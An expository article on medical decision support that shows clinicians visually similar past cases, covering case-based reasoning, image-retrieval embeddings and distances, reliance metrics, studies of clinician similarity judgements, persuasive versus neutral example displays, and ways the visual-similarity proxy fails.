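# Showing clinicians visually similar past cases as decision support, and whether they can tell when to override it

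## What similar-case support is and what overriding it means

Similar-case support is decision support that shows a clinician past cases resembling the present one, with their known diagnoses or outcomes. Suppose a dermatologist examines a dark, uneven spot on a patient's back and thinks it is a harmless mole. She photographs it, and the software finds five similar photographs in an archive and displays them beside hers. Four are labeled "melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer, and one is labeled "benign mole". The software does not give a diagnosis for this patient, but most of the labels suggest melanoma. The dermatologist may change her mind, or she may conclude that the five lesions are a poor guide to this one despite the resemblance.

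The patient's lesion is the query case, and the archive of past cases with known diagnoses is the case base. The five photographs are neighbours, meaning the past cases that the system ranks closest to the query case. Melanoma is the suggested outcome: the diagnosis or result that the system states, or that the neighbours' labels imply. To override is to decide against the suggested outcome. (Rules on human oversight of AI give the word a legal sense as well, which is a separate matter.)

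### The case-based reasoning cycle

Such a display uses case-based reasoning, a method older than image search. Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by retrieving similar solved problems and adapting their solutions. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) give the example of a physician who examines a patient, remembers one he treated two weeks earlier, and uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment for the new patient. They specify that he must be reminded by a similarity in important symptoms, not by the patient's hair colour.

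Their account divides the process into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Retrieving means finding the most similar past case or cases. Reusing means applying the old solution to the new problem, with changes where the two cases differ. Revising means testing the proposed solution, for instance by applying it in the real world, and repairing it if it fails. Retaining means storing what was learned, so that the case base grows. For the spot on the patient's back, retrieval produces the five photographs. Reuse would mean asking whether a label from those patients also fits this one, given her age, the site of the lesion and how fast it has changed. Revision would mean testing the label with a biopsy, and retention would mean adding the photograph to the archive with the biopsy result.

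Medical programs seldom run the whole cycle. Schmidt and Gierl, in *Case-based Reasoning for Medical Knowledge-based Systems*, attribute this to the difficulty of adaptation, their term for reuse and revision together. Outside medicine, developers usually write rules for the differences that might matter between an old case and a new one. Medical cases have too many features for that. In a Munich program for malformation syndromes in children, a single case listed between 40 and 130 features. Some developers therefore gave up on adaptation and built retrieval-only systems, which find similar cases and leave the rest to the user. They also did so because physicians wanted to see earlier cases but preferred to reason about the current patient themselves. The successful retrieval-only systems dealt mainly with images and with changes in organ function over time. Holt, Bichindaritz and colleagues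 (2006), in *Medical applications in case-based reasoning*, still listed adaptation as an open problem.

CASEY, a heart-failure program from 1988, attempted the steps that follow retrieval. According to Schmidt and Gierl, it looked for a similar case and then weighed the differences between that case and the new one. If the differences were minor, it transferred the diagnosis. If they were important, it tried to explain them and modify the diagnosis, and when that failed, it dropped the old case and used general rules. A retrieval-only system has no procedure for rejecting its best match, so the clinician has to do it. Some of these systems help a little by pointing out important differences between the old case and the new one.

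She may also have little information to work with. Aamodt and Plaza do not consider a list of feature values with a class attached a typical case, because typical cases hold richer information. CASEY stored the causal explanation for each diagnosis along with the diagnosis. A photograph labeled "melanoma" is much closer to the bare list. It does not show why the earlier lesion was a melanoma, which she would need to know to judge whether the same reasons apply now.

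### Searching by image, and four meanings of "similar"

Most of these systems find similar cases by content-based image retrieval (CBIR), which searches an archive by what the images show rather than by keywords or labels. In their review *Mind the gap*, Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) describe the need for CBIR in radiology. A radiologist in doubt asks colleagues, opens a textbook or searches the hospital's image archive by keyword. Keyword search depends on written reports that are often incomplete or inconsistent. With CBIR, the radiologist searches with an image or a region of one.

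Sotomayor, Mendoza and colleagues (2021), in *Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval and Intelligent Interactive Visual Browser for Medical Education*, define a content-based image retrieval (CBIR) system as four things: a set *D* of representations of the archived images, a set *Q* of representations of possible queries, a framework *F* that represents both in a common form, and a ranking function *R*(*q*, *d*) that assigns a number to each pair of query and archived image. The system sorts the archived images by that number to find the query's nearest neighbours. In current systems the representation is usually an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image, and *R* is a distance between two such lists. CBIR gives a set of cases, whereas ordinary computer-aided diagnosis generally gives a single response such as "benign" or "malignant", according to *Artificial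 intelligence, machine learning, computer-aided diagnosis, and radiomics*.

Similar past cases are useful for diagnosis only if their similarity is evidence about the disease. Schmidt and Gierl state the general assumption that similar problems have similar solutions, and concede that it is not always true, though it holds in many practical domains. Image search relies on a narrower version, the visual similarity proxy, which uses visual similarity as a stand-in for what matters clinically, such as having the same disease or outcome.

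Two patients can be similar in at least four ways: their lesions may look alike, or they may have the same disease, a similar prognosis, or a similar response to treatment. They may match in one way but not another. Lesions that look alike may be different diseases, since some harmless growths closely resemble melanoma and some melanomas look harmless. Patients with the same disease may differ in prognosis. In melanoma, prognosis depends heavily on how deep the tumour has grown, which a surface photograph shows poorly. Patients with the same disease and a similar prognosis may still respond differently to treatment, because certain drugs work only against tumours with a particular mutation, which no photograph shows. A past case that helps identify the disease may therefore be a bad guide to treatment.

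Early programs used measures of similarity that suited the question being asked. FLORENCE, a system for planning nursing care, forecast how a patient's health might change by finding an earlier patient with a similar overall health status and similar individual indicators. It made a separate forecast for each treatment, because a patient's future health also depends on treatment. ICONS, which Schmidt and Gierl built for intensive care, compared the course of a patient's kidney function over several days with earlier courses, and showed how those had continued. It also checked that each retrieved course was similar enough to be useful, since even the closest course on file may differ a good deal from the patient's own. The same precaution applies to any archive, because a search for the five nearest cases always returns five, even if none of them is similar.

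Image systems have mostly not kept this match between the similarity measure and the clinical question. Spada and colleagues point out that similarity in radiology depends on the task. Diagnosis depends on the lesion's form and the confirmed tissue result, treatment monitoring on change in volume over time, and emergency care on the lesion's location and urgency. Yet current systems use one embedding space and one distance measure for all these tasks, and the researchers found none in their review that lets clinicians choose the kind of similarity when submitting a query. They also warn that even the closest visual match can mislead if its diagnosis lacks reliable confirmation, for example from tissue, microbiology or genetic tests. The neighbouring cases shown to the dermatologist could therefore mislead her by showing a different disease from her patient's or by carrying the wrong label.

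### From imaging requests to neural networks

CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner developed at Yale in the early 1980s, might count as the first case-based reasoner. It answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Medical programs followed within a few years, including PROTOS (1987), which classified hearing disorders, and CASEY.

Radiology first used the method for choosing imaging procedures, a task that involved no image analysis. According to *Case-based reasoning and imaging procedure selection* (1994), ProtoISIS, a descendant of PROTOS, learned from 200 consecutive requests for ultrasound and body CT scans, and its developers tested it on four sets of 25 new requests. It classified 72% of the 100 test requests correctly, and 84% in the last two sets, which implies about 60% in the first two. The developers attributed the rise to experience,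 though the sets were small and some may have been easier. They called ProtoISIS a prototype that needed further work before clinical use.

MacRad, a radiology image resource with case-based retrieval, dates from the same year. *Towards case-based medical learning in radiological decision making using content-based image retrieval* (Welter, Deserno and colleagues, 2011) describes two later image systems used for teaching. ASSERT showed trainees the different appearances of a lung disease, and Casimage added image search to text search in a library of teaching files. Systems of this generation compared features that engineers specified by hand, such as brightness, texture and shape. Radiologists think in terms like "spiculated mass" (a lump with spikes running out from it), and researchers call the difference between these two kinds of description the semantic gap.

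Neural networks narrowed the gap by learning their own features, which also changed what "closest" means. Sotomayor and colleagues trained part of their system to sort chest CT images into COVID-19 and not COVID-19. This training pulls images with the same diagnosis together in the embedding space, even when the lesions differ in size or the tissue differs in type, so the ranking depends less on visual likeness and more on shared labels. The change probably helps retrieval, but it makes the neighbours harder for a clinician to judge by eye, because two images may be close together for reasons she cannot see.

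### Over-reliance, under-reliance and how to measure them

A clinician over-relies on a suggested outcome by following it when it is wrong, and under-relies by rejecting it when it is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the common definition of appropriate reliance as agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is incorrect.

Counting agreements is not enough to measure this. If the dermatologist had thought "melanoma" before she saw the neighbours, her final answer of "melanoma" would reveal nothing about whether she relied on them. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore record a first answer, then show the advice, then record a final answer. They leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and compute two ratios from the remainder:

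- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the suggestion right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the first answer was right and the suggestion wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

In an invented example, a clinician judges 100 lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with a suggestion from similar cases.

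| First answer | Suggestion | Cases | What the clinician does | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps the answer | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 15, refuses in 5 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds firm in 6, gives way in 4 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The clinician ends with 81 right answers, compared with 70 working alone and 80 by following every suggestion. Perfect overriding would give 90, since the clinician, the AI or both were right in 90 of the cases. Choosing when to override therefore gained the clinician one case over following every suggestion, because holding firm saved six cases and refusing good advice lost five.

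Accuracy alone doesn't show how a clinician reaches 81. A second clinician who switches in 19 of the 20 and holds firm in only 2 of the 10 also reaches 81, but abandons eight correct diagnoses after wrong suggestions, instead of four. If the abandoned diagnoses were cancers, few people would consider the two records equal.

The over-reliance rate also depends on the denominator. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe an older convention, the "traditional view", which ignores the first answer and counts every wrong final answer that matches a wrong suggestion as over-reliance. By that count the first clinician over-relied in 14 of 20 cases, or 70%. The narrower count gives 4 of 10, or 40%, because it excludes the ten cases in which the clinician was already wrong and the suggestion agreed. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used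 the traditional convention, ten used the narrower one and two used a third, so over-reliance figures from different studies are often not comparable. In 20 of the 22, the participants were lay people, so the measures have been little tested with professionals.

Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard for appropriate reliance, under which the person with advice must do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The first clinician meets it, scoring 81 with advice, against 70 alone and 80 for the AI. In their own study, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online workers to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, with advice that was deliberately set to be right half the time. With plain advice, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. When the display also highlighted the words behind the advice, relative AI reliance rose to about 39%, a difference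 of borderline statistical significance, and relative self-reliance stayed about the same. The workers did not meet the standard, because their final accuracy was not significantly better than their accuracy alone.

Examples may move the two measures in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features had influenced the AI's prediction. They also had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates have wide margins of error, but this is the pattern to worry about with similar cases, because persuasive cases could mislead clinicians who are right as well as help those who are wrong.

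Schemmer and colleagues note that if a system's errors are random, with nothing to mark them, the best policy is to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the system. Overriding case by case helps only when wrong suggestions have some recognisable feature. With similar-case support, that feature would have to appear in the retrieved cases or in how they differ from the current case.

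These measures are hard to apply to similar cases for two reasons. First, a display of similar cases may not state an answer, so the experimenter has to decide what it suggests. That is easy when it shows four melanomas and one mole, but less clear when it shows three melanomas and two moles. Second, the measures exclude cases in which the clinician and the suggestion are both wrong, ten in the example, because Schemmer and colleagues regard reaching the right answer in such cases as collaboration, not reliance. Similar cases could well lead to that outcome. A dermatologist who sees that none of the five photographs truly matches her patient's lesion may doubt both the suggestion and her own first answer, and send a sample to the laboratory.

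## How image similarity is computed and what it measures

A dermatologist sees five photographs from past cases beside her own, but not the calculation that selected them. Engineers decided what counts as similar at each step of that calculation, usually long before she had a question about this patient.

### From image to vote

The software first crops or shrinks the photograph to a standard size and passes it through a neural network. The network transforms the pixels layer by layer, and in a classifier, the last layer gives one score for each disease. Developers of retrieval systems often use the numbers from just before that layer as the embedding. In *Dissimilar Similarities*, for instance, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues trained a network to sort spine X-rays into two classes and took their embeddings from the last layer before the output.

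Embeddings vary in length. *NeuroCBIR* (Nieto-del-Amor, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reduces a whole brain scan to 32 numbers. The largest network tested in *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues, 2026) produces 2,048 numbers for a square of tissue a quarter of a millimetre wide. In general, no single number represents a visual feature such as "irregular border" or "enlarged nucleus".

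The software then measures how far the query's embedding *x* lies from the embedding *y* of each archived image. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = √[(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ)²]

Cosine distance ignores length and depends only on the angle between the two embeddings, if one pictures them as arrows from the same point:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

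Here *x* · *y* is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and ‖*x*‖ is the length of the arrow. The two measures can disagree. For example, if a query has the embedding (3, 4) and two past cases, A and B, have the embeddings (6, 8) and (4, 3), the Euclidean distance is 5 to A and about 1.4 to B, so B comes first. The cosine distance is 0 to A, which points in the same direction as the query, and 0.04 to B, so A comes first. Many systems avoid this conflict by scaling every embedding to length 1 before the search. Roesel and colleagues do this and point out that both measures then pick the same nearest neighbour.

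Next the software sorts the archive by distance, takes the *k* nearest cases and reads their labels. It can stop there and display the cases, or it can count the labels as votes. With *k* = 5, four melanomas and one mole give melanoma 80% of the vote. The choice of *k* matters for rare diseases, since a disease with three cases in the archive can never collect more than three votes, however large *k* is. (Nieto-del-Amor and colleagues give votes for rarer diagnoses more weight to compensate.)

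Microscope slides need more steps because a slide is far too large for a network to process in one pass. Roesel and colleagues cut each slide into small square patches and compute an embedding for every patch with a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on many slides without diagnostic labels. The pathologist draws a rectangle around the tissue of interest. If the patches inside it have a cosine similarity to one another above 0.8, the software averages them into a single query. Otherwise it sorts them into groups and searches once for each group. It then collects the retrieved patches by patient and scores each patient's case on how well it matches every part of the query and how closely its retrieved patches resemble the query on average. A case with many matching patches scores higher than a case with one chance match. The pathologist sees a ranked list of cases with their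 diagnosis codes and can open the patches behind each match.

The 0.8 threshold, the patch size and the credit for extra patches are all adjustable. Changing any of them could put a different patient at the top of the list.

### What counts as a correct neighbour

Researchers usually measure retrieval accuracy by counting a retrieved image as correct if it has the same diagnosis as the query. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, used this rule on three collections of magnified skin photographs, with 888, 2,750 and 16,691 images. They trained a network to classify the lesions, then compared its class scores with a vote among the 16 most similar images. They measured detection of malignant lesions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than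 a randomly chosen benign one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The vote reached an AUC of 0.842, 0.806 and 0.852 on the three collections, and the class scores reached 0.830, 0.810 and 0.847. None of the differences was statistically significant.

Showing neighbours instead of a class score therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all. This is unsurprising, because both are computed from the same network's features. For the same reason, the neighbours are a poor check on the network's classification. If the network misclassifies a lesion, it will probably also retrieve neighbours from the same wrong class.

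Retrieval did have an advantage with unfamiliar diseases. Tschandl and colleagues took networks that they had trained on only three classes and tried them on a collection with eight. Mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a ranking puts correct answers first, was 0.184 and 0.198 for the networks' own output and 0.368 and 0.403 for retrieval. A network with three outputs cannot name a fourth disease, whereas a neighbour can have any label in the archive. Both scores were still low. (How clinicians fare with such a display is a matter for later experiments.)

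Roesel and colleagues tested retrieval on rare cancers, for which a pathologist might most want to see earlier cases. They used each of 137 archived salivary gland tumours, covering 12 types, to search the others, with a pathologist choosing the region used as the query. With the best of four foundation models, the most similar case had the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time, and at least one of the top five did 81.3% of the time, averaged so that every tumour type counts equally. For the other three models, the most similar case had the right diagnosis 50% to 54% of the time, but with so few cases the differences between models were not statistically significant. When software chose the region instead, the best model's rate fell to 53.5%, so the user's choice of query may matter about as much as the choice of model.

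"At least one of the first five" is a generous standard. A search can meet it with one correct neighbour and four wrong ones, and a vote would then favour the wrong diagnosis. The standard suits a pathologist who wants a list of possibilities to test, but is much less suitable for a clinician who takes the majority label as the answer. Roesel and colleagues also checked whether the similarity score separated correct neighbours from incorrect ones. For the best model the AUC was 0.754, meaning that a correct neighbour outscored an incorrect one about three times in four. The score is therefore a weak but real clue to which neighbours to distrust.

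The figures are lower across radiology as a whole. Nieto-del-Amor and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which Denner and colleagues used general-purpose networks to search 1.6 million images covering 161 pathologies. On average, 58.3% of the ten nearest images shared the query image's label.

Nieto-del-Amor and colleagues used another rule, training their brain-scan system to find other scans of the same person because they considered diagnostic labels too coarse to capture how individual brains differ. The system did this almost perfectly, with a mean average precision of 98.4% on test scans, but its matches were a weaker guide to diagnosis. After removing each person's own scans from the results, the researchers used a vote among the 500 nearest scans to classify the person as cognitively normal, having mild cognitive impairment or having Alzheimer's disease. Balanced accuracy, the average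 of the success rates for the three groups, was 56.3%, compared with 33% for guessing. It was 76.7% on the easier task of distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition.

The brain regions that best identified a person were not the best for diagnosis. The left amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, was among the weaker regions for recognising people, with a precision of 75.5%. Yet neighbours chosen using the left amygdala alone gave a more accurate vote than neighbours chosen using the whole brain, with 57.9% against 56.3% on the three-way task and 81.9% against 76.7% on the two-way task. Removing two terms from the training objective raised recognition to 99.6% but lowered three-way diagnostic accuracy to 52.2%, so the recognition score alone would have made this version look like an improvement.

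Newer benchmarks try to define similarity in ways closer to clinical use. *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026) matches images across linked reports, since case reports commonly cite earlier reports of similar patients. It contains 86,144 pairs from 56,013 reports. Unlike a shared label, a citation records a doctor's judgement that two patients are similar, although doctors also cite cases to contrast them, and published cases tend to be unusual. *MedHEB* (2026) separates three standards of relevance: the label of the whole image, the answer to a particular question about it, and the content of one region. Under the third standard, two chest X-rays with the same overall diagnosis may be irrelevant to each other if the radiologist is asking about a spot in the left lung.

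### Whether clinicians see the same similarity

A retrieved image may have the same label as the query but look nothing like it to the clinician judging it. In two studies, specialists rated the similarity.

Choe, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, built a search system for chest CT scans of patients with obstructive lung disease. Software measured four features of each scan: the extent of emphysema (destroyed lung tissue), the size of the emphysema patches, the thickness of the airway walls and the number of small blood vessels near the lung surface. It then ranked 600 scans by cosine distance on those measurements, without a neural embedding. Two chest radiologists, who did not know the computed order, rated the similarity of the five nearest scans to each of 50 queries from 1 to 5. They gave 64.8% of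 the retrieved scans a 4 or 5. That share fell from 81% for the nearest scan to 50% for the fifth, so the computed ranking generally agreed with the radiologists' ratings.

Several features of the study make the result look better than it is. Each query was a follow-up scan, and the archive held the same patient's scan from three years earlier, which was essentially unchanged. That earlier scan was the top result in 20 of the 50 searches and among the top five in 34 (33, according to one table in the paper). If both radiologists rated all 34 highly, the share of other patients' scans rated highly would be about 59%. The rating scale also referred largely to emphysema and airway walls, which the software had measured. A score of 4 required only two or three similar features, so a highly rated scan could differ from the query in an important way.

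The radiologists also differed from each other, with one giving high scores to 53.2% of the scans and the other to 76.4%. Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.52, or moderate. No search system could match both of them closely. Choe and colleagues hoped to find patients who would respond alike to treatment, but they tested only how similar the scans looked, not whether the retrieved patients' outcomes helped predict a new patient's outcome.

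Cabitza and colleagues compared computed distance with clinical judgement more directly. They took 18 medium- to high-difficulty X-rays of suspected spinal fractures and retrieved four neighbours for each. Two radiologists and two orthopaedic surgeons rated the 72 pairs from "completely different" to "very similar", considering the part of the spine, the features of any fracture and anything else that would help them interpret the first image. The researchers then calculated rank correlations, in which 1 means two sets of scores put the pairs in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

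The clinicians' ratings correlated more strongly with one another (0.64) than their median rating did with the computed similarity (0.41 with cosine distance and 0.34 with Euclidean distance). The paper reports the Euclidean figure as −0.34 because greater distance means less similarity. The difference between the two distance measures was not statistically significant. These figures probably understate how well distance separates similar images from very different ones, because the search had already selected every pair as similar, and correlations shrink when all the items are close together. For a clinician looking at four retrieved cases, though, the order among close matches matters more.

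The four specialists also found the neighbours of little use, rating them 2 on average on a scale from 1 (a waste of time) to 4 (very useful). They rated only a handful of cases, and their ratings don't measure whether the neighbours improved accuracy. Still, these were difficult cases, for which help from an archive ought to be most welcome.

### Training a network on human judgements of similarity

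If the network measures similarity differently from how clinicians judge it, one remedy is to train the network on human judgements. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) did this in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* and tested the result on people.

They first showed online workers a reference image with two others below it and asked which of the two looked more like the reference. Each answer gives a triplet: the reference *r*, the image *a* that the worker chose, and the image *b* that the worker passed over. The network should place *a* closer to *r* than *b*. During training, each triplet adds a penalty, or loss:

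loss = max(*d*(*r*, *a*) − *d*(*r*, *b*) + 1, 0)

The 1 is a margin, the amount by which *b* must be farther from the reference than *a* for the loss to reach zero. Suppose the network places *a* at a distance of 1.4 from the reference and *b* at 1.1. The order is wrong, and the loss is 1.4 − 1.1 + 1 = 1.3. If training swaps the two distances, the order is right, but the loss is still 1.1 − 1.4 + 1 = 0.7 because the gap of 0.3 is smaller than the margin. Once *a* is at 0.8 and *b* at 1.9, the sum is −0.1, so the loss is zero.

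A network that learned only from triplets would know what looks alike but could not name a disease. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the triplet loss with the usual classification loss, which penalises the network for giving a low probability to the correct label:

total loss = *λ* × classification loss + (1 − *λ*) × triplet loss

With *λ* = 1 the network is an ordinary classifier, and with *λ* = 0 it learns only similarity. They used 0.5. They combined both tasks in one network partly for ethical reasons. A developer could use one network to predict the disease and another, trained only on visual similarity, to find a convincing picture to accompany the prediction. The picture would be unrelated to how the first network reached its answer, and they regard this as persuasion rather than justification.

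For the medical test, Liu and colleagues used 3,166 chest X-rays, half normal and half with pneumonia. A hundred workers without medical training answered 20 questions each, giving 2,000 triplets. In 20.69% of the triplets, the worker chose an image from the other class as the closer match, for example a normal X-ray as the closer match to a pneumonia. Workers could make this choice only when the two candidates came from different classes. If the candidates were drawn at random from the balanced collection, about half the triplets were of that kind, and workers chose the image from the other class in roughly four out of ten of them, compared with five out of ten by guessing. Visual similarity as judged by untrained people was therefore very weak evidence of pneumonia. Radiologists would presumably do better, and Liu and colleagues say they eventually want to serve experts.

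### Three ways to choose which neighbours appear

The same embedding can support quite different displays, depending on the rule for choosing examples. Liu and colleagues describe three of these rules, called policies.

The justification display shows the system's predicted diagnosis and the nearest past case with that diagnosis. The neutral display states no answer and shows the nearest case from each possible diagnosis. For a chest X-ray, these would be the closest normal image and the closest pneumonia image. The persuasive display also shows one case from each diagnosis, but it uses the nearest case from the predicted diagnosis and the farthest case from the other. A viewer who picks the more similar image will then almost certainly pick the system's answer, even though the display never states it.

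Liu and colleagues had about 250 laypeople classify X-rays, some with the neutral display and some with the persuasive one. They compared the human-aligned network with an ordinary classifier and added a condition in which the system picked one image at random from each class.

| Choice of the two X-rays | Ordinary network | Human-aligned network |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: nearest from each class | 63.8% correct | 79.1% correct |
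| Persuasive: nearest from predicted class, farthest from the other | 77.0% correct | 90.0% correct |

People got 65.9% right with random examples, so the ordinary network's neighbours were no better than random ones. In a parallel test on butterflies and moths, people got 60.5% right with the ordinary network's neighbours, 77.5% with random pairs and 95.3% with human-aligned neighbours. Both ordinary networks classified more than 97% of the images correctly on their own, so high accuracy in a network evidently does not make its neighbours useful to a person.

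The cause of the gain is less clear. When 50 people compared the two networks' nearest X-rays from the predicted class, they preferred the human-aligned choice only 51.6% of the time, not statistically different from an even split. This comparison left out the neighbour from the other class, which a neutral display also depends on, so the improvement may have come from a clearer contrast between the two images. No group worked without examples, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing neighbours was better than having no support. Even at 79.1%, the laypeople performed far worse than the network alone.

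The persuasive display had the highest scores, but Liu and colleagues included it to test the embedding and advise against using it in practice, warning that it could lead to over-reliance. The danger arises when the network is wrong. If it predicts "normal" for a patient with pneumonia, the display shows the normal X-ray most similar to the patient's and the pneumonia X-ray least similar to it. Both images make the wrong answer seem more plausible, and the viewer doesn't see the more similar pneumonia cases that might have corrected the mistake. The neutral display shows the same two images whatever the network predicts, so a wrong prediction doesn't bias it in this way.

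The experiment could hardly detect this harm. The test set held about 633 X-rays, a fifth of the total, and the ordinary network was 97.3% accurate, so it got only about 17 wrong. The human-aligned versions had similar accuracy. Even if every viewer had followed the display on all of those errors, average accuracy would have fallen by less than three percentage points. Someone with no ability to override the persuasive display, who always followed it, would have scored about 97%, better than any group in the study.

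In a simulation in the same paper, Liu and colleagues generated pictures of two fictional insect species that differ in head and body size, with tail length and texture irrelevant. They then simulated a viewer that compared only tails and textures, and so could not tell the species apart. With the human-aligned persuasive display, this viewer chose the right species every time, because the network had classified the insects correctly and the examples were chosen to match its classification. If the network had been less accurate, the viewer would have repeated its mistakes.

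The neutral display can be unhelpful when a patient's image lies near the boundary between two diseases, because the nearest case from each may look so alike that the viewer cannot tell which is closer. Liu and colleagues suggest that more distant examples with clearer differences might then help more. Their displays also covered only two classes, whereas a skin or pathology archive may hold a dozen or more.

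### How the visual similarity proxy fails

A network can rate two images as similar because they come from the same hospital. Laboratories stain tissue with different fluids and procedures and scan it on different machines, so every slide has colours and textures characteristic of where it was made. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) measured how strongly these differences affect ten pathology foundation models. They examined the 50 nearest neighbours of each of 2,000 tissue patches, which covered five cancer types and came from five medical centres. Their robustness index divides the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. If 30 of a patch's neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, the ratio is 0.75.

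Nine of the ten models scored below 1, so on the whole their neighbours shared the query's hospital more often than its cancer type. The tenth scored 1.2. De Jong and colleagues also examined which neighbours caused the wrong votes, using two cancer types for which they had slides from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the query's own centre. For the model with the strongest hospital signature, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. These errors follow a pattern, so a user could in principle spot them if the display named each case's hospital and scanner. A pathologist who saw five matching diagnoses, all from one laboratory, would have a reason to doubt the match.

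Some newer models do better. *HERO* (2026) reports a related index, the fraction of nearest neighbours that share the query's biological class but come from a different hospital. On slides of lymph nodes with and without metastases, values ranged from 0.019 for an older model to 0.836 for HERO. Most of the models still grouped tissue by hospital before disease, and changes of stain affected every model more than changes of scanner. These results come from HERO's own developers, and the wide range suggests that hospitals should check the model they intend to use.

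Site signatures can also inflate accuracy results. *nnFoundation* (2026) notes that in one established retrieval benchmark, the images without a tumour come from a different dataset than the images with one. A network could score well there by recognising the dataset, so the developers added a breast-imaging test in which both kinds of image come from the same source. Nieto-del-Amor and colleagues found negligible differences between scanner manufacturers and magnet strengths in how well their brain-scan system found scans of the same person. This check did not establish whether the other people the system retrieved tended to share a scanner with the query. The salivary gland tumour slides were all scanned on the same model of scanner, which suits a search within one department but leaves slides from elsewhere untested.

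A gap in the case base causes a different error. If nobody has archived a case of the patient's disease, every neighbour has the wrong diagnosis, and the display looks much as it always does. A neutral display cannot prevent this error, because it can show only the diagnoses in the archive. Roesel and colleagues had to leave out tumour types with only one case, since removing that case for a test would leave no match to find. Pathologists will meet such tumours, and the published accuracy does not cover them. Melanoma and carcinoid tumour had two cases each, and all four models found the matching case first. Basal cell adenocarcinoma also had two, but none of the models did. Two cases may be enough for a distinctive tumour, but two cases of a variable one may not resemble each other.

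A wrong label puts the wrong diagnosis under the neighbour's picture, and if developers also used the label in training, it has helped to determine which images the network places close together. How much a single error matters depends on the display. One wrong label among 16 votes rarely changes the result, but in a neutral display with one image per diagnosis, it can mean that the only example of a disease shows something else. Labels can also go out of date. Roesel and colleagues note that molecular findings continue to separate new tumour types from existing ones, so a diagnosis that was correct when a pathologist archived the case may differ from the one a pathologist would give today.

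Finally, two diseases may look the same. Roesel and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists cannot reliably separate some salivary gland tumours by their appearance under the microscope, and in those cases a better embedding of the same slide will not help much. The neighbours may still be useful if they show several diagnoses, which can help the clinician choose a laboratory test, but they are more dangerous if they happen to share one diagnosis. Training on human judgements does not solve this, because it brings the neighbours closer to what people see, and these diseases look alike to people. A dermatologist who misjudges a lesion by its appearance could then be shown five neighbours that support the same mistake.

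## Psychology experiments on how one remembered case sways a diagnosis

Clinicians compared new patients with past ones long before software could show them similar cases. A dermatologist looking at a dark spot may recall a melanoma she saw last month, or that case may influence her without her recalling it. Psychologists call this exemplar-based diagnosis, in which the clinician classifies a patient by resemblance to particular past cases, or exemplars, and not only by checking signs against rules.

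Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, traces the idea to theories of how people classify everyday things. In these theories, the category "dog" consists partly of many remembered dogs, and people recognise a new dog by quickly recalling a similar one, usually without noticing. Eva (2004), in *What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning*, demonstrates the effect on his readers. He describes a woman with sudden breathlessness, discusses pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung as possible causes, and later repeats the description. The second time, even a reader with no medical training can name both diseases. Real patients never match so exactly, but a partial match can be enough to bring an earlier diagnosis to mind.

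### When a similar earlier case helps

*Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991) reports three experiments in which general practitioners and residents (doctors training in a specialty) diagnosed skin disorders after seeing other cases in the same setting. The doctors were better at diagnosing a new case when it closely resembled an earlier case of the same disease than when the earlier case of that disease looked different.

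The result is informative because it compares cases of the same disease. Seeing one case of eczema might bring eczema to mind later, but that would help equally with cases that look like the first and cases that don't. The doctors also chose from a list that always included the correct diagnosis, so forgetting a disease's name can't explain why they did worse on the dissimilar cases. The effect was still present when the test came two weeks after the first case. It did not depend on whether the doctors gave a quick first impression or argued for several alternatives before choosing. Young (2009) later found that resemblance influenced learners even while they were applying a diagnostic rule.

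Norman cites two later dermatology experiments in which resemblance to an earlier case raised accuracy by about 40% among residents and by 28% to 44% among medical students. He doesn't specify whether these are percentage points. *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* attributes about 30% of diagnosis in the dermatology studies to resemblance to a specific earlier case. The figures may be lower in a clinic, because the experimenters made sure the doctor had recently seen a close match.

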